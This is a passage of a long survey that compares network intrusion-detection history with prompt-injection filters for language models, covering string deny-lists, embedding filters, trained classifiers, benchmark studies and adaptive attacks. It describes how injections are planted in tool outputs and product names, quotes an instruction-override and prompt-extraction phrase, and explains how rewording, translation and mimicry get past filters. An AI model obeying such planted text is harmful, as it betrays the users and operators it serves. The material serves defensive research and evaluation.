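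The experiment did not measure false alarms and used no background traffic. A rule that flagged every web request would have caught every variant of the web attacks, so the results show how much the rules missed but not how many false alarms broader rules would have raised.

### Describing the flaw instead of the attack

*Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2004) proposed filters that each protect against one vulnerability, whatever exploit the attacker uses. The filters were meant to protect systems after a bug was discovered but before a patch was installed. Administrators often delayed patching because a patch could interrupt a service or break something else, and more than 90% of attacks at the time exploited known vulnerabilities.

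Their simplest example is Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads between machines by itself) that attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database. The vulnerability signature matches any packet that arrives at port 1434 and is longer than the buffer allows, and it contains none of the worm's code. An attacker can rewrite all of that code, but a packet short enough to pass the filter is too short to overflow the buffer.

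Some bugs can do damage only at a certain point in an exchange of messages. For these, the filter follows the exchange to that point and then inspects the next message. A developer can write such a filter as soon as someone finds the bug, but can write an exploit signature only after an exploit exists. One disadvantage is that attackers can learn from the filter exactly where the bug is.

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let *P* be a program and *T*(*P*, *x*) the sequence of instructions it executes when it receives input *x*. Let *c* be a test for unsafe behavior, such as writing outside the memory the program has reserved. The inputs that exploit the vulnerability form the set

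*L* = {*x* : *T*(*P*, *x*) satisfies *c*}

A perfect signature flags every input in *L* and no others, and does so without running *P*.

They illustrate this with a small program that accepts the letter "g" in either case, then any number of spaces, then a web address. The program reserves room for four characters of the address and copies it without checking its length. The sample exploit is `g /AAAA`, whose address has five characters. An exploit signature might search for that string. The vulnerability signature, written as a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns), is

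```
[gG] *[^ ]{5,}
```

This signature matches a "g" in either case, any number of spaces, and at least five characters that are not spaces. Replacing the As with Bs evades the exploit signature but not this one. Shortening the address to four characters gets the request past this signature but also makes it harmless.

Brumley and colleagues built a system that derives such signatures automatically from the program's instructions and a single exploit. It took just over a second to produce a signature for a web server overflow that required a file name longer than 677 characters. Another signature, for a bug in the domain-name server BIND, raised no false alarms on 1,000,000 real requests.

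These first signatures covered only the route that the sample exploit took through the program. An attacker could reach the web server's bug with a "get" or "head" request, but the signature matched only "get". The system could cover several routes at once in small test programs, but both real servers had too much code for it to do so.

No signature format is ideal, even in theory. Brumley and colleagues point out that only a signature that is a full program can be exact for every vulnerability, and such a program may never finish running. Regular expressions are fast, but they can't even verify a checksum. When they had to choose, Brumley and colleagues accepted missed attacks rather than false alarms. Matching vulnerability signatures can still be fast enough to be manageable. *NetShield* (2010) reports that a system with 794 of them for web traffic could process at least 1.9 gigabits per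 second on one processor core.

The approach also suited some bugs much better than others. Wang, Guo and colleagues reviewed all 49 security bulletins that Microsoft published in 2003. Twelve described buffer overflows in servers, which were easy to filter and were the only ones a worm might have used. Another 24 required a user to do something, such as open a web page or a file, and were usually hard to filter.

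### Attack code that changes every time

Rule writers could instead have tried to describe the attack code itself. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) investigated whether this was possible. Shellcode is machine code that an exploit delivers and the target runs. Attackers can disguise it by encrypting it with a new key each time and attaching a short decoder that restores it. They can't encrypt the decoder, because the target has to run it first. If any part of the code has a stable pattern, it should be the decoder.

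The researchers generated 10,000 samples with each of six publicly available tools. Some tools always put the same bytes in the same places, which a signature could match. But those bytes differed from tool to tool, so they reflected how each programmer had written the tool rather than what a decoder needs.

Next, the researchers searched for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby memory, as a decoder does, and tested each candidate in an emulator. After several weeks they had found about two million different sequences, with no sign that they were running out of new ones. The sequences had little in common. At eight of the ten positions, the average byte value was between 123 and 153, compared with 127.5 for random bytes.

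Two million is a tiny fraction of the 2⁸⁰ possible sequences of this length, so the result shows that decoding code is widely scattered, not that it is common. Ten-byte fragments are also less constrained than complete decoders, which are typically 30 to 50 bytes long. Song and colleagues nevertheless concluded that modeling malicious code leads to an endless arms race, and that modeling normal content is more promising. They did not recommend abandoning signatures immediately, because defenders could still isolate new attacks quickly. Five years later, Cheng and colleagues found that mutated attack code could still be effective against the three systems they tested.

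This doesn't weaken the case for vulnerability signatures. Slammer could have carried any of the two million sequences, but it would still have needed an overlong packet to exploit the database bug. The rule writer could therefore check the packet's length and ignore everything else.

The advice to model normal content applies to language models only in narrow applications. A chatbot that tracks parcels receives fairly predictable messages, and its operator could reject anything else. A general assistant has no comparable range of normal input, since people ask it about everything, including computer security.

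### String lists for language models

A string rule for a language model is usually an exploit signature, because it contains words that earlier attackers used. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes how researchers compiled a list of 3,963 phrases. They gathered phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, identified recurring structures, varied the verbs, targets and other parts, and removed duplicates.

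They used the list to search more than 1.2 billion web pages for injections, because learned detectors would have taken too much computation. At that scale, a string search may be the only practical method, but it misses injections that are worded differently and matches pages that only discuss prompt injection.

Combining alternative words makes a list of phrases grow quickly. Twelve verbs, eight adjectives and ten nouns give 960 combinations. But somebody has to think of each word, and one missing verb leaves out 80 combinations. Gakh and Bahsi tested filters against attacks that try to extract a system prompt. Vigil's YARA rules were meant to detect phrases that appeared in 27.3% of the attacks, but they caught only 24.8% because they lacked a synonym. Rebuff's looser phrase matching caught 33%. Neither filter flagged any of the 1,000 harmless prompts.

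Relying on particular words can also limit detectors that learn patterns from examples. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes early experiments in which detectors based on whole words recognized role-play and attempts to override instructions, but missed disguised text and indirect injections. Detectors based on short runs of characters handled both better.

### Measuring similarity of meaning

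Embedding filters usually compare a new text with stored attacks by cosine similarity. Written out for a stored attack *a* and a new text *b*, each represented by *n* numbers, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (√(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²) × √(*b*₁² + … + *b*ₙ²))

The top of the fraction is large when the two texts' embeddings have large numbers in the same positions, and the bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths.

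Suppose that the store contains one attack, which tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt. A student then asks, "Why do people tell chatbots to ignore their instructions and reveal their system prompts?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three made-up ones are enough to show the problem:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the stored attack |
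|---|---|---|
| The stored attack | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
| The student's question | (4, 3, 2) | 0.93 |
| A reworded attack | (4, 1, 1) | 0.90 |
| A request for a soup recipe | (0, 1, 4) | 0.15 |

For the student's question, the top of the fraction is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 25. The two lengths are 5 and √29 (about 5.39), so the similarity is 25 / (5 × 5.39), or about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.88, the filter blocks both the reworded attack and the student's question. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lets both through. No threshold can block the reworded attack and allow the question, because the question is closer to the stored attack than the reworded attack is.

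Embedding similarity reflects what a text is about, and the student's question and the attack are about the same thing, but only the attack asks the model to do it. Philosophers call this the distinction between using a sentence and mentioning it. Corll lists quoted or discussed attacks as an unsolved problem for a simple trained classifier too.

### How well embedding filters work

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a filter of this kind with 13,811 stored attack prompts, all in English. It takes the highest similarity between a new prompt *x* and any stored prompt,

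*s*(*x*) = max cos(*x*, *cᵢ*)

where *cᵢ* is the *i*th stored prompt, and flags *x* if *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold. The researchers compared four test sets, using thresholds that kept the false-positive rate to at most 1%. These are the results for English prompts:

| Test set | Attacks or unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that mostly follow familiar templates | 91.9% |
| Prompts from the collection that also supplied the stored attacks | 25.6% |
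| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad set of unsafe content | 3.3% |

In the first result, the embedding filter still caught between 78.5% and 87.7% of the templated attacks when the researchers translated them into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, although its store contained only English. An English string list would have missed nearly all of the translated attacks.

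The last result is less damaging than it looks because Aegis contains many kinds of unsafe content, and a store of injections and jailbreaks isn't meant to recognize all of it. The 25.6% is more worrying because the test prompts came from the same collection as the stored ones. Many harmless prompts were still so similar to stored attacks that the filter needed a high threshold to avoid flagging them, and most attacks fell below that threshold.

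A larger store does not necessarily help. Alanova and colleagues tested the filter on English prompts without holding false positives to 1%. With a quarter of the stored prompts, it caught 94.8% of the attacks and flagged 63.2% of the harmless prompts. With the full store, it caught 98.1% and flagged 80.1%. Both rates rose because adding a stored prompt can raise the maximum in the formula for *s*(*x*) but never lower it. With a fixed threshold, a larger store therefore flags everything that the smaller one did and usually more. A longer list of strings also produces more alarms, but each string matches only texts that contain it, while each stored embedding matches every text near it.

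Detection also depends on the embedding model. At the same limit on false positives, the detection rate for machine-translated Chinese versions of attacks from the second test set was 21.6% with one model and 4.8% with another.

Gakh and Bahsi got much better results. Vigil's embedding search caught 85.9% of the attacks and flagged 1.0% of the harmless prompts. Rebuff's search caught 87.5% and flagged 0.7% with the same store. After the researchers extended the store, Rebuff's search caught 93.0% and flagged 0.6%.

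For several reasons, these results look better than an operator should expect. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts they then reported results on, and the default thresholds had produced many false alarms. All the attacks had the same aim. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests to a document chatbot, which are probably easier to distinguish from attacks than security questions are.

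The extra stored examples also closely matched some of the test attacks. For one class of attack with altered spelling, adding prompts with the same kind of alteration raised detection from 71.8% to 99.7%. Gakh and Bahsi concluded that embedding filters mainly detect the kinds of attack their stores already contain. They therefore criticized Vigil for requiring its embedding search and its trained classifier to agree before raising an alarm. The classifier may recognize a new kind of attack, but the embedding search is likely to miss it and so prevent the alarm.

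### The case against deny-lists

A deny-list blocks content that matches something known to be bad. David C (2025), technical director of platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that blocking known phrases will not stop a determined attacker, who can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways.

His reason is that nothing inside a language model keeps instructions apart from data, which is also how prompt injection differs from SQL injection. Developers can train a model to give some text priority or mark other text as data, but he thinks this adds a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" it.

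The low detection rates for string rules support him. The usual reply is that many attackers copy a published attack without rephrasing it, and a rule can catch a copy using hardly any computation. Brown and colleagues found some support for this when they tested their clustering monitor, since people who develop a jailbreak tend to try many similar versions of it. But the value of a deny-list depends heavily on what share of real attacks on language models are copies, and no study discussed here measures that.

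Speed is a better-supported advantage. In 1999, Snort users had rules for newly disclosed web attacks within hours, and an operator can add a string to a filter just as quickly. An embedding store can also be updated quickly, without retraining, and *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends adding newly discovered attacks to it continuously. In both cases, the operator should first test the new entry on a sample of harmless traffic, as Wang, Guo and colleagues suggested for their filters. Mistakes are also easy to trace with string rules, because the operator can see which rule matched and delete it.

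These arguments are compatible. David C objects to relying on deny-lists for security, while the reply defends them as a first check that uses few resources. An operator who adds a few specific rules loses little, as long as nobody treats a missing alarm as evidence that a text is safe.

### No narrow trigger condition

Signatures can work even when the number of possible attacks is unlimited. Song and colleagues found countless ways to write a decoder, but a single rule about packet length could have stopped Slammer whatever code it carried. Vulnerability signatures like this one work because every exploit of the vulnerability has to meet the same condition. For language models, the question is whether all prompt injections share a condition that a rule can test.

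The definition by Brumley and colleagues requires someone to supply *c*, the test for unsafe behavior. This test is easy to define for a buffer overflow, because no correct program writes outside the memory it has reserved. Software can detect such a write without knowing who sent the input or why.

A prompt injection has no such event, because the model is meant to follow instructions in text. The same request to send Anna a report could be harmless in one setting and an attack in another. To tell them apart, *c* would have to refer to what the user wanted and whose instructions count, and the text of the request contains neither.

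An operator could instead define *c* by its result, such as an agent sending a file outside the company. Software can test for that result, but a filter would still need a description of all the texts that lead to it. Brumley and colleagues derived their descriptions from the program's code. Each comparison the code made on the way to the bug, such as whether the first letter was a "g", became part of the signature. A language model performs broadly the same arithmetic on every text, and the outcome depends on billions of learned numbers rather than a few comparisons that someone could list. The sure way to find out what the model will do with a text is to run the model on it, which a signature is supposed to avoid.

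Wang, Guo and colleagues faced a simpler version of this difficulty in 2004. They judged that bugs attackers could reach through scripts in web pages were hard to filter, because scripting languages are so flexible that a filter would probably have to run each script in a simulation to tell whether it was an attack. Ordinary language is even more flexible, so these hard cases are a closer precedent for prompt injection than Slammer is.

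Some parts of an LLM application do have narrow trigger conditions. Plain text can produce a control token only if the tokenizer converts it into one, and a developer can test for that exactly. Vigil's YARA rules include patterns for forged chat markers and for image links, which can make a user's browser contact an attacker's server. In these cases the flaw is in the software around the model, and a rule can describe it much as Shield described the flaw in SQL Server. But Yang and colleagues found that models also responded to text that merely looked like a turn boundary, which a rule for real control tokens does not cover.

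Embeddings don't supply the missing condition either. An embedding filter flags any text within a chosen distance of a stored attack, so it can recognize a paraphrase or a translation. In a vulnerability signature, the bug itself determines the boundary, so an input outside it cannot trigger the bug. The embedding filter's chosen distance gives no such guarantee, so the filter can miss an attack that nobody has stored, and it can also flag a student's question that resembles a stored attack.

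## Detectors that learn, and tests that mislead

Signatures and stored embeddings can catch only attacks that resemble known ones. From the late 1980s, researchers hoped to escape this limit with anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything else. Such a detector needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones. Anomaly detectors often did well in published tests, but few operators relied on them, partly because the tests poorly predicted how the detectors would perform on real networks. Test scores for the trained classifiers that now protect language models can mislead in similar ways.

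### Learning what is normal

One influential anomaly detector monitored programs' system calls rather than network traffic. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues recorded the calls that programs made when not under attack, and stored every sequence of six consecutive calls. The detector then monitored the running programs and counted the sequences that were not in the store. One unexpected call can raise the count noticeably because it belongs to as many as six overlapping sequences. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that in the experience of the detector's developers, attacks often looked radically abnormal.

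Network anomaly detectors apply the same idea to packets. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, describe a score that their own detectors gave to any value that had not appeared in training:

score = *t* × *n* / *r*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *r* is the number of different values among them, and *t* is the time since a new value last appeared. A new value scores higher in a field where new values are rare. If a header field held the values A, A, B, B, B in training and a C now arrives, the score is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5, because the last new value came three steps ago and the five examples had two different values. If the training values had been A, B, C, D, E, an F would score only 1 × 5 / 5 = 1.

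The formula measures how surprising an event is, and attacks are only one cause of surprising events. Mahoney and Chan noticed that some of their detectors had caught attacks on public web and mail servers because the sender's address was unfamiliar, although such servers constantly receive harmless traffic from new addresses, such as those of first-time customers.

### Why anomaly detection disappointed

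In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used anomaly detectors when machine learning had succeeded in many other fields. They argued that intrusion detection was harder than the problems in those fields, and that much of the research had overlooked the differences.

Sommer and Paxson's main argument is that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than at finding things that are new. Amazon recommends products similar to those a customer has bought. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then determines which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous. That is safe only if the examples cover all normal activity, which they never do on a real network. Sommer and Paxson concluded that learning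 was probably more useful for finding variations of known attacks than for finding unknown ones, although the promise of finding unknown attacks was what had made anomaly detection attractive.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, and a spam message that gets through is a small nuisance. A missed intrusion can do serious damage, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more alarms than analysts can investigate.

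Normal traffic on a single network can also change sharply within hours, in the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs. Researchers had little good data for training or testing detectors, because network owners seldom release real traffic, which contains people's passwords and private messages.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is unusual and telling the operator what it means. The *Broken-Token* filter, which flags text that splits into unusually short tokens, has the same problem.

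These arguments apply more strongly to some filters than to others. Most trained classifiers for language models learn from examples of both attacks and harmless text, as spam filters do, so they avoid the anomaly detector's problem of learning from one class alone. But if Sommer and Paxson are right about what learning does well, such a classifier should catch attacks that resemble its training examples and do worse on others. Normal input to a general assistant also varies at least as much as normal network traffic, and real conversations are just as private.

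### Attacks that look normal

An attacker who knows about an anomaly detector can also evade it by making an attack resemble what the detector has learned as normal closely enough to be accepted. Wagner and Soto called this a "mimicry attack" and showed that it was possible against a detector of the kind Forrest had pioneered. Evading a signature instead involves departing from a known attack. The disguised attack still has to work, which limits the attacker, and a detector with a precise model of normal behavior leaves less room for disguise.

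Wagner and Soto thought this would matter more as a detector became more popular. Attackers adapt to the defenses they meet, and many attacks come from automated scripts, so a script writer needs to solve the problem only once. Wagner and Soto also complained that researchers often measured a new detector by whether it caught the attacks common at the time. Such a test shows how the detector would perform when first deployed, before any attacker had a reason to change.

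The concept applies to text, though filters may not all be equally exposed. A classifier that has learned to recognize the wording of past injections will have trouble with one written like an ordinary business email. An anomaly detector will too, because it has learned to accept ordinary business emails.

### A simulated Air Force base

In 1998, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare the intrusion detectors it was funding. The evaluators wanted data they could give to anyone. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain that they first considered recording traffic on a working network, but this would have exposed private information, and live attacks could have damaged the network. They also considered removing the private information from recorded traffic, but that would have meant checking every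 email, file transfer and web session, and inserting attacks afterwards could have left telltale traces.

They therefore built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and editing files, and made a few machines look like thousands. Some of the emails were generated to match the word and word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages. The evaluators launched more than 300 attacks. Six research groups received seven weeks of data with the attacks labeled, to configure and train their systems, and then two weeks without labels.

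At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of attacks of types found in the training data, depending on the category. In two categories, they missed roughly half of the new attacks, including some that gave a remote attacker full control of a machine.

Lincoln Laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999 and added two weeks of attack-free traffic so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. Eight organizations entered 18 systems. Other researchers kept using both datasets for years because no other dataset of that size was public. The 1999 KDD Cup, a machine-learning competition with 25 entrants, used data derived from the 1998 traffic. Sommer and Paxson were still warning researchers against using the data in 2010.

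### What the evaluators had not checked

The most serious objection in McHugh's long critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), concerned the background traffic. By definition, every false alarm comes from harmless traffic, so a test can measure false alarms only if its harmless traffic provokes them about as often as real traffic does. The evaluators had matched the words in emails and the frequency of various commands, but as far as McHugh could find, nobody had checked whether a detector would raise false alarms at the same rate on simulated and real traffic. He also found no sign that the evaluators had included the strange but harmless packets that Paxson called "crud".

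The simulated base also had very little traffic. McHugh calculated average rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second over four days of the data, for an installation that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. This affects the results because the evaluators reported false alarms per day. If alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector with ten false alarms a day at 50 kilobits per second would have 100 a day in that building.

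A false alarm percentage depends on the unit being counted. If a monitor raises ten false alarms over 1,000 harmless connections of 100 packets each, the rate is 1% of connections but 0.01% of packets. McHugh argued that the right unit is the body of data the system uses to make its decision, which differs between systems. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms without making clear which unit it meant.

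He also found the mix of attacks unrealistic. The data contained 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, and 114 attacks by ordinary users who were trying to gain full control of a machine. On real networks, probes were by far the most common. A detection rate averaged over all the attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an operator would experience. Most of the attacks were also aimed at a few machines, so a participant could have improved a system's score by having it ignore the other machines, though McHugh accused nobody of doing this.

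McHugh accepted the finding that the systems missed many new attacks. A simulated background can make false alarms look too rare, but it does not explain those misses. He also acknowledged that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, and that several researchers credited the evaluation with much of their progress. He thought the most useful part of the 1999 exercise was a follow-up in which the participants explained their systems' errors. Many of the misses were easy to fix because the developers had deliberately left out certain signatures or protocols. The false alarms were less encouraging, since developers attributed them to the normal variability of traffic and to overlap between normal and attack patterns.

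### A detector that should have failed

McHugh had shown only that the data might be misleading. Mahoney and Chan tested whether it was, by building a detector too crude to work.

The detector looked at one byte in each packet that opened a connection to the simulated base. During training, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values appeared. Afterwards it raised an alarm at any value it had not recorded, up to once a minute. Mahoney and Chan tried different bytes, and the third byte of the sender's address worked best. Using that byte, the detector caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) and raised 43 false alarms over the whole test. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

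Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university department's server. The same detector caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, probably because the real traffic came from so many addresses that every value of the byte appeared in training, leaving nothing to flag.

They compared the simulated traffic with the real traffic to find out why the crude detector had worked:

| | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
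|---|---|---|
| Different client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different values of the hop counter | 9 | 177 |
| Different browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| TCP packets with a wrong checksum | none found | about 0.02% |

The real sample had about four times as many connection requests as the simulated one, a gap far too small to explain these differences. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. With so few normal senders to learn, a detector could catch many attacks by flagging unfamiliar addresses. It could also identify many hostile packets by their hop counter, which was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the evaluators had generated the attacks on a different machine.

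A detector could therefore score well by learning how Lincoln Laboratory had built the simulation. This could happen without its developers intending or noticing it, because a learning program uses whatever separates the two classes. Mahoney and Chan's real traffic came from only one server and contained a few suspicious requests, so the mixed data were not a perfect test either. But when they ran five serious anomaly detectors on the mixture, the detectors caught fewer attacks than on the simulated data alone, and the reasons for the remaining detections made more sense.

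### Prompt-injection detectors on an agent's own data

Teams often choose a prompt-injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested whether those scores predict performance inside an agent, using fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models as judges.

The study needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu took them from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so a program can run those calls without a language model and record what the tools return. Every output was harmless because the environment contained no attacks. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

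Liu then planted attacks and labeled the new outputs by comparing them with this clean run. AgentDojo comes with its own attacks. τ-bench has none, so Liu placed attacks from a third collection, InjecAgent, in product names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, a popular benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

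The main measure is the share of injections that a detector catches when its threshold allows 1% of harmless inputs to be flagged. The table shows this share for seven of the detectors and both judges, together with the share of clean AgentDojo outputs that each detector flagged at its default threshold:

| | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
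|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
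| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. A team that chose it for its BIPIA score would have had a detector that missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo at this threshold.

The classifier ProtectAI v2 caught 96.8% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks, which were whole prompts, at the strictest threshold they tried. At about the same false-positive rate, it caught only 0.5% of Liu's attacks, which were sentences buried in AgentDojo's tool outputs.

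Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how the benchmarks ranked the fifteen detectors. It is the number of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (105 here). Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these is statistically distinguishable from zero.

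False alarms were more predictable. The detectors that flagged the most harmless outputs in AgentDojo also tended to do so in τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67. But how often a detector flagged ordinary prose did not predict how often it flagged these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that the user's password had been updated.

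The unit problem McHugh described appears here too. An AgentDojo task produces three or four tool outputs on average, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

AUROC, a common summary measure, doesn't show how badly some detectors do at a strict threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. PIGuard had a respectable AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. But some harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold that let through 99% of harmless outputs also let through nearly all the attacks.

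Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, reached a similar conclusion with detectors they trained themselves. Trained language models did best overall, but no detector led in every test, and a simple word-based detector remained competitive on a benchmark designed to include difficult harmless prompts.

### What the detectors had learned from

Liu looked for an explanation in the detectors' training data. Only two of the fifteen, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, had published enough to check.

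PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with attacks inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's training set for the opening words of each attack and found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half. The developers had followed standard practice, and PIGuard hadn't simply memorized the attacks. Its detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when Liu left out those from the training half. But the same researchers had written both halves in the same way and inserted them into the same kinds of document, so having learned what BIPIA looks like still helped PIGuard on the test.

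A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's words helps a detector catch them in a different kind of text. PIGuard's training set also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool's output. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training set and 55.8% of those with a new one. Training on the words did not help when they appeared in an unfamiliar kind of input. Only nine attacks were new, so the small difference between the rates means little, but a large benefit from training on the attacks would probably have been visible.

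Horizon-Labs is evidence to the contrary. Liu searched the five public collections in its training data that contain injections in documents or tool responses, and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. The detector still caught the most injections on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms. However, its training data resembled those two benchmarks in form, because it also contained structured outputs with instructions planted inside.

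Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Sommer and Paxson would have predicted something close to this, though they were writing about attacks rather than the documents that contain them. The evidence is strongest for PIGuard. It is only suggestive for the field as a whole, because Liu could audit only two detectors and the searches found exact copies but not paraphrases.

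Other results in the study fit less neatly. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, but it caught 95.2% of the injections in τ-bench and only 20.1% in AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's developers don't mention any agent data, yet it caught more than half of the injections on both benchmarks with hardly any false alarms. Wolf Defender did well on both, but its training data are not public, and its developers had evaluated it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks. Training on agent-style inputs seems to help, but it isn't always enough and may not always be necessary.

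Detection rates also depended on the kind of attack. Some of BIPIA's injections are instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard's first version caught 39%, and every other detector or judge shown in Liu's breakdown caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 69% of one type of code attack but only 1% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu told the judge to look for unrequested actions or tasks and did not try other instructions, so the judge might do better with different wording.

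At least one of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, could not have benefited from having seen the test, because its training data end six months before AgentDojo's release. Both judges also had the user's request, which helps in deciding whether an instruction belongs there. But giving Sheltron the request lowered its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0% and raised its false-positive rate on τ-bench's clean outputs from 4.4% to 69.7%, probably because its developers had not trained it to use the request in this way.

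BIPIA misled in much the same way as the DARPA data. In both, a detector could do well by learning how the researchers had built the test, and false alarms looked rarer than they would be elsewhere. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of BIPIA's harmless inputs but 20.0% of AgentDojo's. Liu's own test also has this problem to some degree. AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulations with tidy, synthetic records, and Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, so the exact rates would differ on real web pages and mailboxes. Some of the 1% thresholds are also fragile, since AgentDojo's test had only 585 harmless outputs and about six of them determine the threshold. For the Llama judge, the 95% confidence interval on AgentDojo runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

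### Attackers who know the filter

All of Liu's attacks are static, meaning their authors wrote them without any of these detectors in mind. An attacker who had studied a particular detector would probably do better against it, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses of several kinds, not only filters, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues criticized earlier tests because researchers had mostly reused fixed collections of old attacks or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defense. Wagner and Soto made nearly the same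 criticism in 2002.

A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defense works, as Paxson assumed when he designed Bro, and who has enough computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. The test should also include human attackers, because skilled people still found successful attacks that automated methods missed. Finally, somebody has to check that the successes are real and don't just exploit a flaw in the scoring. Ptacek and Newsham used their control machine for the same purpose.

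Even an adaptive attack can only show that a defense can fail, not prove that it is secure, because other attackers might find a way in that the testers missed. Testing with attacks also doesn't measure false alarms, so the tester has to run the same filter at the same threshold on harmless inputs from the application it will protect.

Some operators may reasonably care about a weaker attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken but did not try to measure how hard it was. A filter that stops copied attacks and makes new ones harder to develop can still be worth having, even if a skilled attacker could get past it. Static tests measure the value of such a filter fairly well, provided that the attacks and harmless inputs resemble what the application receives. They become misleading when a vendor or researcher presents the results as evidence that the filter can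 resist any attacker.

### Better training and tougher testing

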